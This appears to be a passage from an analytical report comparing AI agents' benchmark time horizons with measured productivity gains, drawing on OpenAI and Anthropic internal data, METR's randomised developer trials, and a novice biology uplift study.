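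The failure rate may appear to fall as agents work because tasks differ in difficulty, rather than because agents become more reliable. Ord pointed out in 2025 that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging over them produces a falling failure rate even when the rate is constant within each task. METR's data can't easily distinguish these explanations, because they record whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, not when each attempt failed.

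*On economics of ASI agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that splitting a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts at the high initial failure rate. That follows only if an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If the rate only appears to fall because some tasks are easy and others hard, splitting the plan doesn't have this disadvantage.

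### Horizons at 80%, 90% and 99%

The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it greatly affects horizons at higher reliability. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The other values are calculated from the formulas, not measured on that model.

| Success rate | METR's curve with $\beta = 1$ | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate ($\kappa = 0.6$) |
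|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The data don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton's curve fitted better than METR's for seven language models and worse for seven others. He estimates that telling the two apart at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR's suite has 228. In the fits Ord compares, the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve as more plausible, but calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

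The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is easier to measure. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours, again a ratio of at least five. Individual models can differ from this pattern. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon.

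If horizons double every four months, the constant-rate formula implies that the 99% horizon reaches a given length about two years after the 50% horizon does. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the delay is nearly three and a half years. A laboratory that needs 99% reliability before it can let agents work unchecked could therefore wait years after the 50% horizon looks sufficient, whereas one that checks everything could benefit much sooner.

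Task length also affects the size of the benefit. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a constant failure rate, and every task needs 15 minutes of briefing and checking:

- On a 15-minute task, delegation makes the person slightly slower, because the overhead is as long as the task.
- On a 30-minute task, the speed-up is 1.7.
- On an 80-minute task, it is 2.5, close to the best this agent can do.
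- On a four-hour task, it is 1.8.
- On an eight-hour task, it is 1.3.

A benchmark's average score combines results on tasks of all these lengths, in proportions its designers chose. Two laboratories with the same agent could see very different gains if only one of them can split its work into 80-minute pieces.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published data on tasks that its own researchers handed to agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide what to scale up.

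An AI classifier estimated how long a person would need for each task in the researchers' sessions and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and these may well include the work that is hardest to judge.

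The time saved by delegation depends on how long each intervention takes, which can range from ten seconds for a correction to an afternoon of debugging. Suppose a researcher delegates a six-hour task and spends an hour briefing the agent and checking its work. If she also has to intervene twice for 15 minutes each, she spends 1.5 hours in total and works four times as fast. If the two interventions take an hour and a half each, she spends four hours and works only 1.5 times as fast. Both cases would count in the data as a success with interventions.

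The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If briefing and checking take an hour and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, delegation saves time when the success rate is above 33% for a three-hour task, or 17% for a six-hour one. On those assumptions, the success rates for both kinds of task passed these thresholds between March and October, but the October speed-ups would still be small, about 1.1 times for the three-hour task and 1.2 times for the six-hour one.

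The longer tasks also succeeded more often than a constant failure rate would suggest. If tasks in the second group are about twice as long as those in the first, a 46% success rate on the first group implies 21% on the second, well below the reported 35%. This fits Hamilton's finding, although researchers may also be handing over only the long tasks they expect to go well.

The success rate varies a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A 25% success rate would save time only if briefing and checking took less than a quarter of the time needed to do the task without an agent, or if failures were easy to repair. Even the 79% rate may be less useful than it looks, because an unnoticed fault in a large training run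 can be very expensive.

### The 15-minute horizon

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, used the September data to compare benchmarks with real research. OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimated that their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and little different in July alone. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours (Naam gives four in a later post). Naam extrapolated from a general index of benchmark performance that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times his figure for real research tasks.

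In November, Naam repeated the exercise with newer data from OpenAI and similar data from Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He argues that the gap between benchmark-based projections and the real horizon is growing, because the projections rose much faster between June and October.

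Part of the gap comes from different ways of counting time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for somebody with little prior context, such as a new hire. People who know the code can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. METR's measured three hours is 12 times Naam's 15 minutes, so familiarity could account for most of that difference if OpenAI's task times are those of experienced insiders. OpenAI describes them only as the estimated time a human would take. Naam's larger ratios depend on extrapolated horizons.

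According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Such changes could also hide progress, because the measured horizon can stay the same if researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI did see delegation shift towards higher-level and longer work during the year.

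Naam's figure is also a poor guide to time saved, because it counts every human intervention as a failure and uses an 80% standard that many delegated tasks don't need. Suppose a 15-minute task takes five minutes to brief and check, and the researcher redoes it if the agent fails. An agent that succeeds 86% of the time more than doubles the researcher's speed, and delegation saves time at any success rate above about 33%. The success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled from March to October, which matters for delegation even though the 80% horizon was still about 15 minutes.

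His standard makes more sense for his own question, which was whether AI could soon improve itself without people. That would require agents to complete a series of many research tasks with nobody to catch the failures. An agent that succeeds at each task 80% of the time would complete ten in a row only about 11% of the time. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cites, on the other side of the debate, METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. But Anthropic's researchers were still steering their agents, so METR's guess can be right even if agents left alone are reliable for only 15 minutes.

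## Agents working alone and researchers working with AI

Researchers sometimes hand an agent a whole task and wait for the result, but they also split tasks with agents, correct them partway through and run several at once. A benchmark that tests agents working alone does not measure these other uses, so its scores can greatly underestimate or overestimate the time that AI saves researchers who work alongside it.

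### Failed tasks that still save time

Suppose a task has ten steps that would each take a person 30 minutes, and an agent can do nine of them. Working alone, the agent fails the task every time, so its autonomous score on such tasks is zero. A researcher who knows which step the agent can't do spends 30 minutes doing it herself and five minutes checking each of the other nine. She finishes in 75 minutes instead of 300, a task speed-up of 4.

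The score is also a poor guide to improvement here. An older agent that could do only five of the steps would have scored zero too, and she would have needed 175 minutes. A newer agent that can do all ten scores 100%, and she needs 50 minutes. Going from five steps to nine saves her 100 minutes but leaves the score at zero, while going from nine to ten saves 25 minutes and raises the score to 100%.

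A researcher can use an agent's partly successful work only if she can check the steps separately and a failed step doesn't ruin the ones after it. If the agent makes a bad choice in step two and builds everything else on it, she has to redo most of the work. Benchmarks that give partial credit, as PaperBench does with its rubric, give more information about partial success than benchmarks that record only a pass or a fail.

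In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR treats benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capabilities and impacts, because agents rarely do as well in practice as on the tests. That is reasonable for agents working alone, but the scores are not necessarily an upper bound on what a person gains from an agent. In this example, the agent's score is zero and the person works four times as fast with its help.

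### Passed tasks that save nothing

Suppose an agent passes 90% of tasks that take an expert one hour, when the prompt contains all the context. A benchmark's designers write that prompt, but in a laboratory the expert has to write it herself. This takes her 50 minutes because much of what the agent needs is only in her head, such as which dataset has a fault and why the team gave up on the obvious method. If she redoes the tasks the agent fails, her expected time is 56 minutes per task. Five minutes of checking brings it to 61, so delegating takes longer than doing the task herself.

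She gains much more if she can reuse the context, although the benchmark score is 90% either way. If one 50-minute briefing covers ten such tasks, she needs 160 minutes in total instead of 600, a speed-up of 3.75 times.

METR's comparison of outside contractors with the maintainers of one of its own code repositories gives some idea of how much context helps. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues that METR staff needed to fix and split one in two. Three of the resulting tasks took a maintainer five minutes each, but took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before merging.

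Three AI models from 2024 tried the same tasks, and contractors' times predicted the models' success better than maintainers' times did. One five-minute job was to write simple comments in ten files, and the models failed all of their about 30 attempts at it. On the other two, OpenAI's o1 averaged more than 0.8 on a scale where 1 means ready to merge. Kwa and colleagues observed that contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

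This affects how to read a time horizon, because METR's task times mostly come from people with little context. If an agent completes a job that takes an outsider 80 minutes and a maintainer five, the maintainer saves at most five minutes. Maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to review a solution, so they would save only a minute and a half, or a little more if the easy issues were quicker to review. METR designed its main benchmark tasks to need little context, so insiders should have less of an advantage on them, but the benchmark therefore barely tests whether an agent can pick up context on its own.

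Six tasks from one repository are weak evidence, and newer agents can find much more of the context without help. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days, though it presumably picked the example because it went well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a broader estimate, that time horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third of those on METR's suite. This is only the author's judgement, but the gap is much smaller than Naam's.

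### Several agents at once

An agent with a given benchmark score can speed up a researcher by different amounts, depending on how many copies she runs at once and whether she counts elapsed time or only her own. Suppose each of her tasks would take her four hours, and an agent finishes one in three hours, during which it needs 30 minutes of her attention. If she runs one agent at a time, each result arrives 1.3 times as fast as before and takes an eighth as much of her time. If she runs four at a time, she gets 16 hours' worth of work every three hours, or 5.3 times her old output. Six agents take up all her attention, so her output can't rise above eight times what it was.

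Running agents in parallel is now common. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. This counts all running time, including any spent on work nobody used. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on its own AI system, measured agent actions per human prompt among 22 of the developer's staff. The typical ratio rose during development, as did the differences between people. The report acknowledges that a rising ratio doesn't show what the delegated work is worth.

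METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried to measure how much human attention coding agents save. It covers 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge read each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the successful parts of the work. To measure the time people spent, METR counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each window only once, even if the person was working with several agents.

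The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the largest savings, 11.6 times, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once. He writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, so his agents can sometimes run for one to three hours or more while he starts others. The other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents, and their savings were between 2.1 and 6.3 times. METR can't say whether running more agents caused the larger savings. But all seven used the same tool in the same month, so differences in benchmark scores probably explain very little of the more than fivefold difference between people.

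METR calls these figures soft upper bounds on productivity gains and believes the true gains are substantially lower. The top user spent about 11 hours a day with Claude Code, so a time savings factor of 11.6 implies roughly 130 hours of engineering a day, the output of 16 full-time engineers. Some of this is work that nobody would have done by hand. In the most extreme session, he sent two messages asking for an evaluation of 23 software tools, and the judge estimated that this was 13 hours of work. Without an agent, he might have looked at three or four. One staff member went through eight code changes, and the ones they wouldn't have made without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time.

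The judge also seems to overestimate how long tasks take people. METR compared its estimates with 34 human ones, and the judge's were longer in most cases. One reason is that staff specialise, so they do their usual tasks faster than a general engineer would. When several staff estimated their own time savings over a few days, every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts. The count of human time is probably too low, which would also inflate the savings, because it leaves out time spent reading an agent's code without typing.

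Finally, the transcripts cover only the tasks that people chose to give Claude Code. In METR's example, a researcher who codes for four hours at four times her normal speed and spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done that day. The bound is soft because people might save even more time using AI on tasks outside Claude Code, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

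In Epoch AI's Codex study, the share of contributors' days with more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% to 8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI similarly warns that its estimates are only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### Who should choose the next step

A researcher and an agent can also share decisions. Anthropic tested how well its models make them, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, gave several Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It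 preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

This doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement. Even a mediocre alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. This second set favours the researchers, because a strong move is hard to beat.

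Neither figure is the rate at which the model would win on an ordinary decision. If a share $q$ of ordinary decisions were like the detours and the rest were like the strong moves, Mythos Preview would win with probability

$$w = 0.64q + 0.20(1 - q)$$

The model's win rate is above 50% only if more than 68% of decisions are like the detours. If 10% are, the model wins about 24% of the time. Anthropic doesn't estimate this share, $q$, and many decisions are probably somewhere between the two kinds.

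The detour moments are more useful for comparing models with each other, since all the models faced the same ones. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that newer models make better suggestions at difficult points, although each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points. The judge could see the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to guess the outcome of the model's suggestion.

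The results suggest that a model's advice could often help a researcher when she is about to go wrong, but would usually do harm if it replaced a good decision. How much she gains therefore depends on whether she can tell which situation she is in. That may be hard, because a researcher who starts on a detour presumably thinks it is a good idea.

### People, agents and pairs on the same tasks

The most direct way to measure the gain from working together is to give the same research tasks to people, to agents, and to people working with agents. No published study seems to have done this for machine-learning research. RE-Bench and Anthropic's weak-to-strong project compared people against agents, but neither tested people working with agents. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring the difference between a model alone and a person using it, and notes that none of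 the benchmarks it links to has published scores for people working with models.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and AI could tell, from descriptions of two research ideas, which had performed better in experiments. Researchers need this skill when they decide what to try. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding papers was right 64.4% of the time.

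That is a difference of seven questions out of 45, so chance could account for much of it. The full set of 1,585 pairs gives stronger evidence that the system has some skill, because it was right on 77% of them. Leading models without the special training did no better than guessing. The experts never saw the system's predictions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have improved on them or overruled the correct ones.

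Studies from other fields suggest that a person working with an AI often does worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better on average than people without it. But only 171 of the results could be compared with the AI working alone, and in those, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task.

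These averages may not apply to research. Results varied greatly between experiments, and AI agents searched for the experiments and extracted the data. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that their comparisons between ways of working don't establish causes. Still, an experiment that compares people with and without AI can find a large benefit even when the AI would have done better alone.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests comparing human-AI pairs with AI alone on about 50 new tasks every few months, for roughly $10,000 per model. It adds that a simple version of the experiment would reveal little about how much the gain varies between people.

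### When the autonomous score becomes the better guide

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes a way to put all these cases in one formula. It writes performance on a task as

$$Y = f(K, L)$$

where $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ is the number of minutes of human time. An autonomous score measures $f(K, 0)$. In the ten-step example, the result is a failure when $L$ is 0 and a finished task when $L$ is 75. In the example with the 50-minute prompt, the benchmark reports a success with $L$ at 0 only because it doesn't count the time someone spent writing the prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) also argues for testing people and AI together. It says that developers rarely optimise for qualities such as well-judged trust while benchmarks rank agents in isolation.

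As agents improve, the researcher can check less often, and the autonomous score becomes more informative. Suppose she has the same ten-step task, but the agent's failures are now random. She can check every step, which takes five minutes per step, and redo the ones that fail. Or she can check only the final result, which takes ten minutes, and redo the whole task if it is wrong. The table shows her expected time if her checks catch every error.

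| Steps the agent gets right | Tasks it completes alone | Time if she checks every step | Time if she checks only the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 200 minutes | 310 minutes |
| 80% | 11% | 110 minutes | 278 minutes |
| 90% | 35% | 80 minutes | 205 minutes |
| 95% | 60% | 65 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |

Checking only the result becomes faster for the researcher once the agent completes about 85% of tasks alone. Above that point, the time she saves depends directly on the share of tasks the agent completes alone. Most of the saving below that point comes when this share is still low. An agent that completes only 11% of tasks alone cuts her time from 300 minutes to 110.

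The switch from researchers working with AI to agents working alone should come first for work that is easy to check. Redwood Research explains that on such software tasks, an agent can write its own tests and then spend a very long time improving its solution against them. A person contributes little between the start and the end, so a benchmark of similar tasks is a reasonable guide to what the agent will do in practice. The switch will take longer for tasks that need a lot of unwritten context or whose results are slow to check.

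Chess shows that human help can stop improving an AI's results. According to *Cyborg evals*, programs were better than the best humans by 2005, but a human with a program still beat a program alone for another couple of years. People dispute whether such pairs had any advantage between 2010 and 2017, but they have had none since. However, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas in research somebody also has to decide what is worth doing.

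Research at the leading laboratories had not reached that stage by mid-2026. OpenAI had 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, which leaves at most 19 minutes of human time for each hour that an agent runs. Researchers also have other work, so they can't watch every step. But people had to step in on most of the longer tasks that succeeded, and high-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents produced. For tasks like these, the number of minutes a researcher spends per finished task is a better guide than the autonomous score.

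## Randomised trials of AI assistance on real tasks

The most direct way to measure how much time AI saves people is to time them on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without it. If people choose when to use AI, they use it on the tasks that suit it, and the difference in times partly reflects that choice. METR has run two such randomised trials with experienced programmers. In the first, AI made them slower. The second is hard to interpret because by then many programmers didn't want to work without AI.

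### METR's trial in early 2025

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, and the project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, splitting anything that would take more than two hours into smaller tasks. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then used a simulated coin flip to determine whether they could use AI for that task.

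When AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested, so leaving faults for reviewers to find would not have made AI look faster.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

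$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the time the task took, $A$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\beta$ is the effect of AI on the logarithm of $T$. Including the forecast adjusts for task difficulty, because the AI group had by chance received slightly harder tasks. The AI tasks took 34% longer in a simple comparison of average times, and 19% longer after this adjustment.

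Almost everyone had expected the opposite. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result:

| | Change in completion time with AI | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
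| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The measured slowdown has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, which only just excludes zero. Resampling the developers as well as the tasks gives a somewhat wider interval. But the result held in many other checks. For example, on tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' own reports.

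The recordings also show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting for it took about 4%, so neither activity alone accounts for the slowdown.

### Felt speed and measured speed

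The developers were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help. If they had judged its effect correctly, it should hardly have slowed them down. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism, itself a finding of the trial, among the likely causes of the slowdown.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

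One participant, who maintains a web-browser engine written in JavaScript, later described how this happened. The agent repeatedly failed to follow the project's conventions when writing tests, despite many examples in neighbouring folders. It also relied on outdated knowledge of web standards instead of reading the current text. A batch of tests that should have taken an hour took more than four. The participant still found that getting the agent to do repetitive work with as little help as possible felt like a game, and was more engaging than writing similar code over and over. Without AI, the participant just sat down and worked on familiar code. This is one person's recollection, and some of the developer's tasks without AI also took much longer than forecast.

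If Cursor made the work easier, that could also explain why 69% of the developers kept using it after the trial. A tool can be worth having if it makes work easier, even if the work takes longer, so people's enthusiasm for it is not a measure of speed.

METR (2025) considered the finding that people misjudge their speed-up much more robust than the slowdown itself, which it suspected might disappear with other ways of working or later models. The developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by about half. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same proportion, the twelvefold productivity they reported, according to The Indian Express, would be about eightfold. But nobody has shown that the error is the same size with newer tools, or among people who have used them every day for a year.

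### The second trial

METR (2026) began another trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of them smaller and newer than those in the original trial. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new developers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). These are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

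METR thinks the figures are probably too low. The trial required developers to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing share refused. They are probably the ones who expect AI to help them most. If they are even roughly right, the trial has lost the developers with the largest gains, which biases the measured speed-up downwards.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Leaving out such tasks also biases the measured speed-up downwards, and a few omissions can have a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it,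 a speed-up of 2. If the developer withheld the 20-hour task, the measured speed-up would be 1.05.

Even with all ten tasks, a regression like the one in the first trial would estimate that AI cut times by only 24%, because it averages proportional changes and gives a 20-hour task no more weight than a two-hour one. It is also unclear whether the 20-hour task should count as 20 hours, since the developer might never have done it without AI.

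METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This gave developers less reason to accept working without AI, so the cut probably increased both kinds of selection and lowered the estimate further. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because some of the difference between their results may come from who was willing to work for $50.

Running several agents at once also makes task times hard to measure, and the direction of the error is unclear. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. AI looked slower than it was if they reported the whole period, but faster if they reported only the time they remembered spending on the task and forgot some of the checking.

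Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the recorded times without AI are too short, which again understates the gain from AI. The quality of the finished work sometimes differed too. Completion times understate AI's benefit if developers used it to add tests and documentation, and overstate it if they accepted worse code.

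METR concludes that the estimate is likely a lower bound, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown. It adds that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. This is somewhat reassuring about the typical developer, but less so about research laboratories, whose staff probably resemble the heavy users who refused to take part.

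An independent analyst re-examined METR's public data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter, and found that AI reduced completion times by 6% across all developers. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the developers may have had some idea of where AI would help, and the tasks they withheld could well have shown larger gains. The evidence for this is weak, because the analyst tried several ways of dividing the tasks and preferred one that gave a large difference.

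The reanalysis also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% reduction in task time. It then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, which gave an overall reduction of 20%, or a speed-up of 1.25. This usefully shows how far the estimate moves under a strong assumption about selection, but it can't detect gains much larger than those in the sample, such as when a 20-hour task takes two hours with AI.

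The two trials come closest to providing two points on a curve relating benchmark scores to speed-up. Between early 2025 and August 2025, the time horizon of leading models rose from about one hour to about three, and it kept rising during the second trial. The measured speed-up rose from 0.84 for the original group to 1.22 for those who returned, a 1.45-fold improvement. If the trials are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for that improvement is 1.05 to 2. This interval is wide and doesn't account for the changes in pay, participants and tasks, so the data can't be used to fit the curve.

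### Why the first trial and the benchmarks seem to disagree

The slowdown was compatible with models' strong results on programming benchmarks at the time, because those results did not imply that AI could do the trial's tasks alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and the trial's tasks took two hours on average. If the model failed at a constant rate over time, it would complete a two-hour task about 25% of the time.

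Even that is too optimistic, because METR bases its horizons on the working times of people who are new to the code. If a task that takes a maintainer two hours would take a newcomer four, the model's chance of success falls to about 6%. A maintainer who spends half an hour briefing the agent and checking its work, and does the task herself when it fails, would then need about 2.4 hours on average, 19% longer than without AI.

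The half-hour figure is invented, and its exact match with METR's result is a coincidence. The developers also worked alongside AI much more than this example allows. Still, the example shows that a one-hour horizon and a 19% slowdown can both be correct. It was a mistake to expect a large speed-up from the benchmark results without allowing for the time lost to failed attempts.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: over-optimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and important context that nobody had written down. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any single cause.

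The familiarity explanation has reasonable support. In the first trial, the slowdown was larger on tasks that developers said they already knew how to do. Contractors also took much longer than insiders to work on METR's own code, which suggests that insiders have less to gain from AI. The second trial supports the explanation less. Its new developers worked on more varied projects, including less mature ones where AI should have helped more, but their measured gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. The intervals for the two groups overlap so much that this isn't strong evidence against the explanation.

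*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 paper, contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which freelancers finished a programming task 56% faster (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The paper attributes the difference to task complexity. The freelancers had to write a basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. Becker and colleagues point out that many similar programs probably appear in the models' training data, so the task may have favoured AI.

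Much larger trials inside companies have also found gains. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more. But a count of completed tasks can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before random assignment.

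Unreliable output was probably a bigger obstacle in early 2025 than it is now. Developers in the first trial accepted fewer than 44% of what Cursor generated, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have become more reliable since then, though maintainers in METR's later patch review still rejected many solutions that passed tests.

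Another possible explanation is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools well. METR trained them, but only 44% had used Cursor before. The first analysis seemed to show that experience mattered, because the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including them brought the estimate for experienced users to about zero.

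The wide differences in time savings among METR's own staff suggest that skill may matter more with newer agents. The first trial provides little evidence about running several agents at once, because the developers mostly worked with AI on one task at a time. Cursor also typically generated no more than a few thousand tokens (word fragments), whereas newer agents can work for hours. The maintainer of the browser engine would now write detailed instructions and run all nine AI-assisted tasks in parallel.

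### Novices in a biology laboratory

A biology trial shows that capable models can also fail to help people who know very little about the task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Such models could outperform experts on biology benchmarks. The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

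The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference in success on any individual task was statistically significant, although 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier.

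This is weaker evidence against a benefit than it sounds, because so few people finished. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A post hoc analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but a very large one is unlikely.

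Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gap between this result and the benchmarks. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, but novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. For example, when the task was to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences, and people with AI asked for the right materials no more often than people without it. The novices may also have got less out of the models than skilled users would. Two in five never uploaded an image, though neither uploading images nor using AI more predicted success at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

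Between the second week and the eighth, novices with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The beliefs of METR's developers did not change in this way. One possible reason for the difference is that a failed laboratory procedure is easy to see, whereas the developers ended up with working code with or without AI and had no comparable sign that AI had slowed them down.

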